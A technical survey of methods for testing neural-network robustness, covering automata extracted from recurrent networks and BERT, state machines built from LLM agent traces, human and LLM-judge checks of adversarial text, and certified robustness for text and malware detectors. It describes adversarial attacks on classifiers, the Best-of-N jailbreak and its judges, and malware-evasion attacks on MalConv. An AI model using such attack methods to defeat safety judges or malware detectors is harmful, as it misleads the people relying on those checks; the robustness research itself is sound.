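A language model can also answer the queries. *L\*LM* (2024) describes a method that learns a DFA from labelled examples and a description of the task in ordinary language. The language model answers "yes", "no" or "unsure", and the DFA always fits the labelled examples. Learning improved when the model could answer "unsure" and when the method allowed more queries. Such a DFA could serve as an oracle for a task that people can describe but not formalise, although its rules could include errors from the language model's wrong answers.

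### Automata with weights

A DFA can only accept or reject, but many networks output a score. A weighted automaton does too. It starts with a list of numbers $\alpha$, multiplies the list by a matrix for each symbol it reads, and combines the final numbers using weights $\beta$:

$$g(w_1\dots w_n)=\alpha^{\top}A_{w_1}A_{w_2}\cdots A_{w_n}\beta.$$

Two numbers are enough for a crude sentiment score that handles "not". Let $c$ be the current sign and $s$ the running score, starting at $c=1$ and $s=0$. "Good" adds $c$ to $s$, "bad" subtracts $c$ from $s$, "not" reverses the sign of $c$, and other words change nothing. In matrix form, with $(c,s)$ as a row,

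$$A_{\text{good}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_{\text{not}}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The automaton correctly scores "the plot is good" as 1 and "the plot is not good" as -1, although the sentences differ by only one word. But "not" reverses the score of every later word, so "not long, and the acting is good" also scores -1. Correcting this requires a longer list of numbers, and the size of each word's matrix grows with the square of the list's length. With a list of 100 numbers, each matrix has 10,000 entries, so a vocabulary of 50,000 words requires 500 million entries.

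*DeepCover* (Golshanrad and Faghih, 2024) lists three groups, led by Okudono, Ayache and Wei, that extracted weighted automata from recurrent networks. It also reports a warning from Ayache and colleagues that such automata may not reproduce the behaviour of LSTM networks. A related kind of automaton uses next-symbol probabilities as its weights. *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries* (2024) describes learning these automata from trained networks by querying the probability of whole strings, and reports low errors with relatively few states.

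### Automata from transformers

Clustering requires a hidden state for each step, but BERT processes all the symbols at once. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a recurrent network to reproduce BERT's answers and its vector for the whole string. They then applied the method of Weiss and colleagues to this copy. They used roughly 1,000 strings per language, mostly over two symbols, and trained both BERT and the copy for 200 passes through the data.

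| Language | BERT correct | DFA agrees with BERT |
|---|---|---|
| grammars 1, 2, 4 and 7 | 100% | 100% |
| grammar 3 | 92.2% | 97.3% |
| grammar 5 | 53.1% | 75.7% |
| grammar 6 | 50.2% | 76.0% |
| binary numbers divisible by 3 | 47.8% | 69.1% |
| binary numbers divisible by 5 | 51.4% | 72.2% |

Where BERT had learned the language, extraction worked very well. Zhang and colleagues also count the lower values as a success because they are well above 50%, but that comparison is too generous. Half the strings belonged to the language, but BERT didn't necessarily accept half of them. If it accepted 75%, a DFA that accepted every string would have a fidelity of 75%. The 99.6% for parity is odd, because the DFA was extracted from the recurrent copy, which agreed with BERT on only 49.9% of the strings.

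The automata for grammar 3 and for divisibility by 3 had around 30 states, although five are enough for the first and three for the second. Zhang and colleagues take the extra states as a sign that BERT memorised sequences instead of learning the rule. The extra states could also come from the recurrent copy, which was trained on only about 1,000 strings.

### Automata for sequences of numbers

Sequences of prices, temperatures and other measurements have no finite alphabet. *Extracting Robust Register Automata from Neural Networks over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses an automaton with registers, memory cells that each hold one number. At each step the automaton compares the new number with those in its registers, moves to another state and may store the new number.

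Their example is a pattern that traders call "higher highs and higher lows". Prices are in an uptrend if every peak is higher than the last peak and every trough is higher than the last trough. An automaton with four states and three registers (for the last low, the last high and the previous price) can recognise this pattern. The table shows each step of the automaton on the prices 0, -1, 5, 3, 7, 9, 6, 8.

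| New price | What it establishes | Last low | Last high |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | the price is falling | none | none |
| 5 | -1 was a low | -1 | none |
| 3 | 5 was a high | -1 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 was a low, above -1 | 3 | 5 |
| 9 | the price is still rising | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 9 was a high, above 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 8 | 6 was a low, above 3 | 6 | 9 |

The automaton accepts this sequence. The last low before the final price is 3, and the automaton accepts any final price above that. The final price is 8, so it would have to fall by 5 to change the answer.

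Hong and colleagues also define the pattern in words, counting a price as a low only if the next price is higher. No price follows the final one, so under this definition it can never be a low, and lowering it can't break the pattern. If the final price were 2, the automaton would reject the sequence, but the sequence would still fit the verbal definition. An evaluator has to choose between the automaton and the verbal definition before interpreting the radius of 5.

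When every price may change, a program can still find the smallest change that alters the automaton's answer. The automaton only compares numbers, so the smallest change always moves prices to, or just past, a value that already occurs in the sequence, in the automaton's rules or as a limit of the search. This leaves a finite number of values to try, and the program searches them by finding the shortest path through a graph of the possibilities. The running time is polynomial for a fixed number of registers but grows exponentially as registers are added. For example, ten candidate values allow 1,000 combinations in three registers and a million in six.

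The user still has to supply the distance. Hong and colleagues implemented four:

- the change in the last number
- the sum of all the changes (Manhattan distance)
- the number of changed positions (Hamming distance)
- edit distance

They tested 18 languages with a radius of 1. For strictly increasing sequences, both networks counted as robust under the first two distances and not robust under the other two. Replacing one number with an arbitrary value can always break the order, as when 3, 5, 9 becomes 3, 100, 9. A total change of less than 1 can't break it if neighbouring numbers are at least 1 apart.

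Like robust error, these verdicts count a changed answer as a failure even if the correct label has also changed, as it has for 3, 100, 9. This is useful to a trader, because a buy signal that depends on the last few cents is weak even if it is correct.

They trained an LSTM and a transformer for each language on 100,000 sequences of up to 50 entries. They tried three methods for learning the automata: a version of $L^*$, a constraint solver, and a local search that makes random changes and keeps improvements. When they learned automata from correctly labelled sequences, each method had 30 minutes per language and 738 sequences to match. The automata learned in time labelled between 96.7% and 100% of these sequences correctly. The $L^*$ method took at most 17 seconds for most languages but ran out of time on the three price patterns. On "higher highs and higher lows", the solver took 28 minutes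 and local search took about two minutes.

The next table covers the robustness checks, which used automata learned from the networks. Each method was tested on 144 combinations of language, network and distance.

| Method | Robust | Not robust | Undecided | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L^*$ | 19 | 73 | 52 | 15.4 |
| constraint solver | 34 | 102 | 8 | 80.3 |
| local search | 32 | 104 | 8 | 36.8 |

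A "not robust" verdict is more certain than a "robust" one because it comes with two nearby sequences to which the network gives different answers, and anyone can check them by running the network again. A "robust" verdict depends on how closely the automaton matches the network. The method accepts an automaton if it disagrees with the network on at most 5% of the sampled sequences. (The paper prints the required agreement as 0.05, which must mean 0.95.) This gives 95% confidence that the two agree on at least 90% of sequences drawn in the same way. The network may answer differently on the other 10%, and some of those sequences could lie within the radius that seemed safe based on the automaton. For the paper's version of grammar 6, with the LSTM and Manhattan distance, the solver returned "robust", but the other two methods found counterexamples.

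### What blocks text and speech

If each word is a symbol, text has a finite but very large alphabet. An automaton with 30 states and a vocabulary of 50,000 words has 1.5 million transitions. A thousand 20-word reviews cover at most 20,000 of these, so clustering would have to infer the rest.

The number of states can also grow quickly with the length of a text. Suppose a passage lists which of 20 guests came to a party and then asks about one of them. If two lists differ on any guest, a question about that guest has different answers, so by the Myhill-Nerode theorem the automaton must be in different states after reading the two lists. It therefore needs at least $2^{20}$ states, over a million, to record who came.

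Speech has no ready-made symbols, and two recordings of the same word rarely match exactly. Registers don't solve this, because knowing which of two samples is larger doesn't identify a word. Golshanrad and Faghih nevertheless built state machines from recurrent networks trained on eight spoken commands, such as "stop" and "left". They clustered the networks' hidden states with k-means and judged the clusters partly by "purity", which compares the labels of the hidden states in each cluster. Because the states of such a machine are groups of the network's hidden states, the machine can't replace the network for evaluating new recordings.

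They used the state machine to analyse the network instead. A second model used the states that an input passed through to predict whether the network would get that input wrong. Given one input that the network got wrong and one that it got right, this model assigns a higher risk of error to the wrong one more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The state machine can also show which of the network's states a set of test recordings has not reached, which helps an evaluator choose further recordings.

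Even with a good automaton for text, no method could confirm in general that it matches the network. Hong and colleagues point out that recurrent networks and transformers can in principle carry out any computation, so questions about their robustness are generally undecidable. Checking whether they match a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is generally undecidable for the same reason, as is checking whether two programs behave alike.

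Real networks have limited precision, so the comparison is possible in principle, but it is no easier in practice because a hidden state of 100 32-bit numbers has $2^{3200}$ possible values. Evaluators therefore estimate fidelity from samples, and the estimate depends on which samples they choose. The networks that van der Poel and colleagues tested did much worse on pairs at the border between labels than on random strings, and fidelity could drop there too. An evaluator who uses an extracted rule in a robustness test should measure its fidelity on the changed inputs in that test.

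### State machines for language-model agents

Recent work on language models avoids the vocabulary problem by simplifying the input first. Much of it concerns agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps, for example by running commands on a computer. *ATLAS* (2026) calls the difference between raw commands and usable symbols the "vocabulary gap". It uses a language model to sort the commands and outputs into a small set of categories. Alergia, an older algorithm, then merges similar states to produce a probabilistic automaton.

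*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds automata from records of which step directly followed which. They take milliseconds to build and can predict an agent's next step or warn that a run is likely to fail. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) searches for a short program that summarises what has happened so far. In two simulated environments, the summaries often preserved the agent's performance with much less input, though the possible reduction in length varied considerably between tasks.

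With a few dozen symbols, an automaton becomes practical again, but someone or something has to decide which commands count as the same. If deleting a file and moving it both count as "change files", the automaton treats them as interchangeable, and a test based on it can't detect an agent that deletes a file it should have moved. Choosing the categories is the same problem as choosing a perturbation set, and in *ATLAS* a language model makes that choice. The machines in *Automata from Agent Traces* also come only from positive examples, with no examples of what an agent must not do. They can flag an unusual step, but that step may be correct.

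## Checking with people and models that the label has survived

Whichever distance or rule an evaluator uses for text, some of the altered texts will no longer have their original label, and finding them means reading a sample. People can do the reading, or a language model can do it if the evaluator has first checked the model against people. A check with human readers could go as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the altered texts and mix in unaltered ones, without telling the readers which are which.
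2. Have each reader label the texts as if they were new.
3. If the test also requires the meaning to stay the same, show the original and altered versions side by side and ask about that separately.
4. Collect several answers per text, and decide in advance how many readers must agree.
5. Compare the results for altered and unaltered texts.

Readers label the altered text before they see the original, because seeing the original would let them know which label to expect. An altered text passes this check more easily than a check on meaning, because a change in meaning often leaves the label the same. Readers also label unaltered texts as a control, since they sometimes disagree with the dataset's label even on these.

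### A survey of nine attacks

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 adults questions of this kind. They used over 3,000 reviews of at most 50 words. Nine attacks had altered some of these by replacing words until a classifier changed its answer. Each participant first saw five altered and five unaltered reviews in random order, never two versions of the same one. Participants labelled each review as positive or negative and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. Later they compared altered reviews with the originals and rated whether the meaning was the same, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes).

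| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Meaning kept, 1 to 4 | Readers suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 55.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 | 68.5% |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 | 63.9% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 | 59.1% |
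| all nine | 71.9% | 2.11 | 60.3% |
| unaltered reviews | 88.8% | – | 21.4% |

Each attack's label score is based on 88 to 233 answers, so it has a margin of error of about 5 to 7 points. The scores for FGA, TextFooler, Kuleshov and IGA do not differ significantly from the score for the unaltered reviews.

BAE and CLARE did worst at preserving labels, although readers found their texts less suspicious than most. Both use a language model to propose words that fit the gap left by the original word, and "awful" fits a film review as well as "wonderful" does. An evaluator has to choose between asking whether the label survived and asking whether the meaning did, because the results can differ. Kuleshov's texts nearly always kept their label, but their average rating for meaning was the same as that of PWWS's texts.

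Readers disagreed with the original label on 28.14% of the altered texts. They also disagreed on 11.22% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks account for about 17 points of the 28. How many labels changed depends on what the attacks did to the texts. Suppose they reversed the label of a share $v$ and left the others as clear as before, and that readers misjudge 11.22% of texts of either kind. Then

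$$0.2814=v\,(1-0.1122)+(1-v)\cdot 0.1122,$$

which gives $v\approx 0.22$. Now suppose instead that the attacks made some texts so muddled that readers could only guess. Guessing produces a disagreement half the time, so the share of muddled texts would be $0.1692/(0.5-0.1122)$, or 44%. The truth probably includes both effects, since readers rated the clarity of altered texts at 2.60 out of 4, compared with 3.44 for unaltered ones. Several answers per text would help to separate the two cases, because readers agree about a reversed label and split over a muddled text.

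Dyrmishi and colleagues found that changing more words made texts more suspicious and less clear, and preserved less of their meaning. But they found no correlation between the share of changed words and how often readers gave the original label. A stricter limit on changed words would therefore make the changes harder to notice, but probably wouldn't make readers more likely to give the original label.

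The results on grammar may contain a mistake that other surveys could repeat. Participants answered the question "Does the text respect grammar rules?", where "yes" means that there are no errors. The paper reports, as a surprising result, that texts with errors looked less suspicious than texts without. It also reports that errors became rarer as more words changed, although LanguageTool detected more of them. Accidentally counting "yes" as an error would explain both results. BERTAttack had the fewest reported errors of any attack but the most when readers compared its texts with the originals, which also suggests that the answers were reversed. A few practice texts with obvious errors would reveal such a mix-up before the survey starts.

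### What the filters of Adversarial GLUE removed

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, collected five answers per text. They attacked models on five tasks from GLUE, a widely used set of language tests, and kept an altered text only if it passed four filters:

1. It fooled all three of their models, not just the one it was made for.
2. The attack had changed at most 15% of the words. (For rewritten sentences, a similarity score replaced this limit.)
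3. At least four of five readers agreed on a label.
4. That label was the original one.

Readers qualified by labelling 20 practice examples with at least 85% accuracy. Of 100 candidates per task, 70 qualified for film reviews but only 33 for MNLI.

The filters removed more than 85% of the successful examples for most attacks. After filtering, every attack had a success rate below 11% on every task. According to the paper's abstract, around 90% of the examples changed the meaning or misled human annotators, but annotators never saw most of the removed examples. The next table gives averages for the five attacks that alter words. The RTE task, like MNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

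| Task | Did not fool all three models | Too many words changed | Readers rejected | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film reviews | 61.5% | 16.0% | 12.0% | 10.4% |
| MNLI | 41.4% | 39.4% | 13.6% | 5.6% |
| RTE | 56.0% | 21.4% | 13.1% | 9.5% |
| QNLI | 63.6% | 18.6% | 12.5% | 5.4% |
| QQP | 50.7% | 34.0% | 10.3% | 5.0% |

Together, the two automatic filters removed 77% to 85% of the examples, though the paper's text gives 60% to 80%. An altered review that fools BERT but not RoBERTa may still be valid, so the share removed does not measure how many labels changed. Readers rejected 54% to 71% of the examples they read, or 10% to 14% of all the examples.

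Even that is partly due to a strict rule, which requires at least four out of five readers to choose the original label. In most of the rejected cases, too few readers agreed on any label. They settled on a different label for only 18% to 31% of the texts they read. Qualified readers labelled 80.4% of unaltered MNLI examples correctly. If they erred independently, at least four out of five would be right on only 75% of those examples, so the rule would reject a quarter of them. For unaltered film reviews, which readers labelled correctly 89.2% of the time, it would reject 9%. The readers' batches contained only altered texts, so there is no direct control.

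The first filter may also have made the remaining texts less valid, because all three models should change their answers when the correct label changes. This could partly explain why readers here rejected 63% of the TextFooler reviews, whereas readers in the 2023 survey labelled TextFooler's reviews almost as accurately as unaltered ones. Readers here rejected only 22% of the reviews altered by TextBugger, which adds typos.

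### Correcting a success rate

To correct an attack success rate, multiply it by the share of successes that are valid:

$$\text{corrected rate}=\text{reported rate}\times\frac{\text{valid successes in the sample}}{\text{successes in the sample}}.$$

In the earlier example, a model gets 900 inputs right and a search fools it on 270 of them, a success rate of 30%. If people read 100 of the 270 and find 78 valid, an estimated 211 of the 270 are valid, and the corrected rate is 23%. With a sample of 100, the 78% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the corrected rate could be between 21% and 26%.

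The result depends heavily on which examples count as invalid. For TextFooler on film reviews, the figures from *Adversarial GLUE* allow four different answers:

| Successes that count | Success rate |
|---|---|
| all | 95% |
| all except those that readers gave a different label | 75% |
| only those for which four of five readers agreed on the original label | 35% |
| only those that also passed the two automatic filters | 9% |

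The figures in the middle two rows rest on the assumption that readers would have rejected the same share of the texts they never saw. The 9% depends on transfer between models and the limit on changed words as well as on validity, so it is not the share of valid attacks.

The corrected rate is a lower bound on how often valid changes can fool the model. The search usually stops at the first change that fools the model, so if that change is invalid, the search may miss a valid one. The evaluator would have to check validity during the search to find it.

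Correcting for invalid rewrites can also reverse a comparison between attacks. *AtomEval* (2026) studies language models that rewrite true or false claims to fool automatic fact-checkers, and it uses its own automated check for validity. In one setting, Mistral-7B's rewrites succeeded 90.03% of the time, but only 15.11% of attempts were both successful and valid. GPT-4.1 succeeded less often, but 51.66% of its attempts were both successful and valid. In another setting, GPT-4.1's success rate was 41.07%. A conventional similarity filter lowered it to 40.27%, while the validity check lowered it to 2.13%.

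### Language models as judges

A language model can read thousands of altered texts in the time a person needs for a few dozen. Researchers call a model used this way a judge. Whether its judgments can replace human ones depends on the kind of mistakes it makes, which a single agreement figure may not show.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, add typos and other changes to well-known sets of exam-style questions. They count a change as harmless if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to find it. GPT-5 checked 2,400 questions with the four riskiest changes: typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. It rejected five, so the reported preservation rate is 99.8%. Three experts who labelled a smaller sample agreed with one another in 89.2% of cases, and GPT-5 agreed with them in 94.0%.

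The 94% agreement between GPT-5 and people is less reassuring than it seems, because GPT-5 approved almost everything. If it approved a similar share of the shared sample, then nearly all the disagreements, about 6% of the questions, were cases that people rejected and GPT-5 approved. Damaged questions could therefore explain part of the drop in accuracy under the most harmful word-level change, which averaged 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5.

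Judges can also be too strict. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, used two judges to check edits that should change one property of a text and leave another alone. The judges saw both versions in random order and did not know which was edited or what was supposed to have changed. One set had 210 restaurant reviews that people had rewritten to reverse the opinion of the food. According to human labels, the opinion of the service stayed the same in all of them. Both judges accepted only 41% of these edits. They also had to reject clumsy wording and other major changes in meaning, so some rejections were probably right, but Klein reports that the two judges agreed only poorly to moderately with each other. The judges also accepted some edits that added or removed a negation in product reviews, and other model readers later found fault with 12% to 22% of these.

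Several influences on judges have nothing to do with validity:

- **The judge's instructions.** *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded a judge's instructions in four ways. Human annotators confirmed that the versions asked for the same thing, but the verdicts were not consistent across them.
- **Spelling.** GPT-4o's performance at judging long answers fell by 9% to 10% in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) after DeepWordBug had garbled some letters.
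- **Tone.** *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apology at the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.
- **Format.** For *perturber* (2026), a service that generates harmless changes to text, a judge compared 313 pairs of texts. It tended to treat a restructured data file as a different message.

The spelling result matters most here, because a judge that makes mistakes on text with garbled letters is a poor choice for deciding whether such text keeps its label.

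*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical test for whether a model may replace human annotators. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares that person's answers, and the model's, with those of the remaining annotators. The model passes if, for at least half of the annotators, it does at least as well as the person left out, after an allowance for its lower cost. This is fairer than requiring a fixed level of agreement, because it accounts for how often people disagree. In a sample where 94% of the changes are harmless, though, a judge that approves everything could still do well. The evaluator should add some changes known to alter the label and report separately how many the judge catches.

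### Searches that find the judge's mistakes

A judge that passes such a test on a random sample may still be too unreliable to use inside a search. If a judge approves only 1% of invalid changes and a search tries 500 invalid changes to one text, the judge has a $1-0.99^{500}$, or 99.3%, chance of approving at least one, assuming independent errors. The search then counts that change as a success. As the search tries more candidates, the judge's mistakes make up a larger share of its successes.

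*A Coin Flip for Safety* measured this for a different question, whether a language model has given a harmful answer to a dangerous request. One attack, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and selects the answer that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks, but it had the lowest once the rates were multiplied by the judge's precision (the share of answers flagged as harmful that people also consider harmful). People did not find the answers from other attacks more harmful as those attacks went through more rounds of optimisation.

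The study collected 6,642 human labels, all for answers that one judge had already flagged. Of these labels, 1,437 (22%) were "harmful". (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) On a balanced selection, four other judges did little better than chance. One of them was right on 45% to 58% of the answers to unaltered requests, depending on which of two models had answered.

These judges would be more accurate on ordinary answers. The study left out every answer the first judge considered safe, including plain refusals, which are easy to classify. But an evaluator who counts successes also looks at flagged answers, so the low accuracy applies to the answers that determine the count. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

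### When the judge and the model share errors

A judge is a language model, and may fail on the same texts as the model under test. In a test for sensitivity failures, a changed answer counts only if the judge classifies the label as unchanged. If a typo causes both models to err, the judge rejects the change as invalid and the evaluator discards a real failure. Suppose a model fails on 100 valid changes. A judge that wrongly rejects 10% of valid changes, independently of the model, leaves 90 failures in the count. If it wrongly rejects 60% of the changes that fool the model, only 40 remain, and the model looks much more robust than it is. If the judge and the model always gave the same label, the test would be circular, like testing a network against a perfect copy of itself.

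*LBA* (2026), which presents an attack on text classifiers, used GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the original film reviews correctly. On reviews altered by five attacks, the score that *LBA* uses to detect changed meaning was between 61% and 66%. Some of the attacks may have changed what the reviews said, or GPT-4o may have been misled by the same changes as the classifier, and only human readers could tell which.

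The usual remedy is to use a different model as the judge. For *perturber*, the judge was a larger model than the one that rewrote the texts, and edit distance was a second check because a judge's approval of near-identical texts proves little. *Brittlebench*, by contrast, used GPT-5 both as a judge and as one of the models under test, and GPT-4o helped to judge paraphrases that it had written itself.

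A different model helps only if it makes different mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the four judges were right on 51% to 59% of the balanced answers, where individual results are given. Each judge's accuracy was 34% to 45% on answers where exactly one of the other three was right, and it fell as low as 17% where all three were wrong. If their errors had been independent, each judge's accuracy would not have depended on how many of the others were right. A majority vote among such judges repeats the errors they share, and near-unanimous verdicts were sometimes wrong.

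Another reply is that the judge has an easier task than the model. The judge sees the original next to the altered text and only has to decide whether the difference matters, whereas the model has to label the altered text alone. This should reduce shared errors. To measure by how much, the evaluator can have people read a sample of the changes that fooled the model, including those the judge discarded. If people consider many of the discarded changes valid, the judge has been removing real failures from the results, and the evaluator can use the sample to correct for this.

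## What a certificate under edit distance guarantees

Readers and judges can check only the changes they are shown, whereas a certificate proves that the model gives the same answer for every change within its radius. Running the model on every changed input is rarely possible. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, calculate that editing up to 128 bytes of a program file can produce more than $10^{308}$ different files. Methods for sequences therefore have to bound the model's possible answers without trying every input.

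### Ranges for word vectors

A network first turns each word into a vector. Interval bound propagation replaces each number in the vector with a range and works out the range of possible outputs. Suppose a tiny sentiment model has these invented vectors, computes the score $2a-b$, and answers "positive" if the score is above 0.

| Word | $a$ | $b$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| great | 4 | 3 | 5 |
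| fine | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| mediocre | 3 | 2 | 4 |

An evaluator lists "great" and "fine" as allowed replacements for "good". Across the three words, $a$ lies between 2 and 4 and $b$ between 1 and 3, so the score is at least $2\cdot 2-3=1$. This proves that every listed replacement keeps the answer "positive". The lowest score of any listed word is 2, but the bound is lower because the ranges include the point (2, 3), which scores 1 and matches no word. The ranges also include "mediocre", which the evaluator did not list, so the proof covers that word too. In a deeper network, the program repeats the calculation for each layer.

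Some methods certify a region around a vector without listing any words. In the example, a ball of radius 0.9 around "good" contains infinitely many vectors but no other word, so a proof for it covers no change that a writer could make. The ball includes "mediocre" at radius 1 but doesn't reach the synonym "fine" until radius 1.41. Huang and colleagues similarly note that adding -0.09 to a byte in a program file does not give another byte.

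*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) examines Text-CRS, a method whose certificates cover limited changes to word vectors and word order, and converts those limits into numbers of inserted or deleted words. For any text of more than two words, the certificates did not guarantee robustness to even one arbitrary insertion or deletion.

If a word list lets any word replace any other, the ranges at each position have to cover the whole vocabulary. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, point out that the ranges then include every sentence of the same length, which makes a proof impossible. Most methods that use such ranges therefore allow only synonyms, and depend on the quality of their synonym lists. These methods also assume a fixed length, which rules out insertions and deletions.

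In 2019, Po-Sen Huang and colleagues got round the first problem by running the early layers on every changed text and computing ranges only afterwards. That was practical for typing errors with neighbouring keys, which gave at most 722 versions of a news text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues extended the method to all single-character edits, which gave up to 85,686 versions. The method then took 31.5 seconds per text on average, longer than the 29.1 seconds it took to run the whole model on every version.

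### Deleting words at random

RS-Del and CERT-ED change the model instead. They delete each word of the text with probability $p$, have an ordinary classifier label what is left, and repeat this many times with new deletions. The most frequent label is the answer, and its score is the probability that a single round produces it.

The radius follows from comparing a text with a changed version in which $r$ words have been replaced:

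1. With probability $p^r$, the random deletions remove all $r$ of the words that differ.
2. In that case the same words remain from both texts, so the classifier treats them identically.
3. The results can differ only in the other cases, which have probability $1-p^r$. No label's score can therefore rise or fall by more than $1-p^r$.
4. If $\mu_1$ is the winning label's score and $\mu_2$ the runner-up's, the winner stays ahead as long as

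$$\mu_1-(1-p^r)>\mu_2+(1-p^r).$$

Solving for $r$ gives

$$r<\frac{\log\big(1-\tfrac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{2}\big)}{\log p}.$$

The certified radius is the right-hand side rounded down. Huang and colleagues prove that insertions and deletions do no more harm than substitutions, so the same radius holds for edit distance.

With a deletion probability of 0.9 and scores of 0.95 and 0.05, the formula gives $\log 0.55/\log 0.9\approx 5.67$, so the radius is 5. Replacing five words can move each score by at most $1-0.9^5\approx 0.41$, which leaves the winner ahead by 0.54 to 0.46. With six, the limit is 0.47, and the runner-up could win by 0.52 to 0.48. For the same two scores, a deletion probability of 0.8 gives a radius of 2, and 0.95 gives 11.

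Heavy deletion makes the method useless for very short texts. At a 90% deletion rate, all five words of "the plot is not good" disappear in 59% of the rounds. Any text of six words or fewer ends up empty in more than half of the rounds, and an empty text always gets the same label, so that label wins whatever the text says.

Computing the scores exactly would require checking $2^n$ deletion patterns for a text of $n$ words. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues instead used 1,000 random patterns to choose the label and 4,000 to estimate upper and lower bounds on the scores. Each certificate therefore holds with 95% confidence. It applies to the vote, not to the underlying classifier, a RoBERTa model trained on texts with deleted words.

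| Dataset | Average words | Words deleted | Accuracy, ordinary RoBERTa | Accuracy, CERT-ED | Median radius in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam-assassin (spam) | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| SatNews (satirical news) | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

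At 90% deletion, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of 6, so the median radii for spam and LUN are as high as they could be. Raising the deletion rate to 99% increased the median radius for spam to 25 but lowered accuracy to 84.2%. The IMDB reviews are about as long as the spam messages, but their median radius is much smaller and smoothing lowers accuracy on them more. Huang and colleagues suggest that sentiment is more sensitive to small changes, such as adding or removing "not".

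With 90% deletion, certification took between 2.4 and 5.8 seconds per text on an A100 GPU. For the median IMDB review, the certificate covers every text within two edits, which is at least $10^{14}$ different texts if the vocabulary has about 50,000 words.

### Why a radius in bytes makes sense for malware

Huang and colleagues first applied random deletion to MalConv, a network that takes a Windows program as a sequence of bytes and classifies it as malicious or benign. They used two datasets, Sleipnir2 and VTFeed.

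| Dataset | Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median radius in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | none | 98.9% | – |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 |
| VTFeed | none | 98.9% | – |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 |

With 99.5% deletion, the model classified 91% of the Sleipnir2 files correctly with a certificate for at least 128 bytes. The computing cost was high. At 95% deletion, certifying the 13,904 test files took 65 hours, or about 17 seconds per file, whereas the ordinary model classified all of them in five minutes. VTFeed took 500 hours, or 65 seconds per file. (The code was not optimised, and the deletions ran on an ordinary processor.)

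A change of 137 words would turn most reviews into a different text, but 137 bytes are only about 0.06% of a typical program in the dataset. More importantly, the radius here measures an attacker's effort, not whether a reader would notice the change. An attacker has to alter the file while keeping the program working, and many attacks do this in small steps, so more edits mean more work. Huang and colleagues also ran a set of detection rules used in industry and found that in 83% of matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule. Editing those bytes would evade most of the rules.

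A certified set of files also includes programs that no longer run or no longer do any damage. Huang and colleagues consider this harmless because it only makes the guarantee stronger than necessary. That seems right for malicious files, since flagging a broken virus does little harm. The argument is less convincing for harmless files. Changing the address from which a program downloads its updates may take only a few bytes and could turn it into malware, but a detector certified at a large radius would still classify the program as harmless.

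Adjusting the voting threshold reduces this problem. The adjustment raised the median radius for malicious files from 137 to 578 bytes and lowered it for harmless files to 10, while the error rates hardly changed. Huang and colleagues introduced it for a different reason, which is that attackers seldom gain anything from having a harmless file flagged.

Among the published attacks that Huang and colleagues tried, the certificates mainly excluded those that rarely worked even without the defense. Two attacks on file headers change a median of 17 and 58 bytes, which is within the 137-byte radius, but they fooled the undefended detector at most 1% of the time. The attacks that often succeeded change between 17 kilobytes and 2.1 megabytes. One of these, GAMMA, adds parts of harmless programs to a malicious file. It evaded the smoothed detector for 54% of the files from Sleipnir2 and all of those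 from VTFeed.

### Limiting the effect of one edit

Abad Rocamora and colleagues need neither random deletions nor a list of replacements. Their method, LipsLev, limits how far a single character edit can move the model's scores. Let $g(x)$ be the margin, the winning label's score minus another label's. If one edit changes the margin by at most $G$, called a Lipschitz constant, then $r$ edits change it by at most $rG$, and the winner stays ahead for

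$$r<\frac{g(x)}{G}.$$

With a margin of 2.7 and $G=1$, any two edits leave the answer unchanged. When there are more than two labels, the certificate uses the smallest radius.

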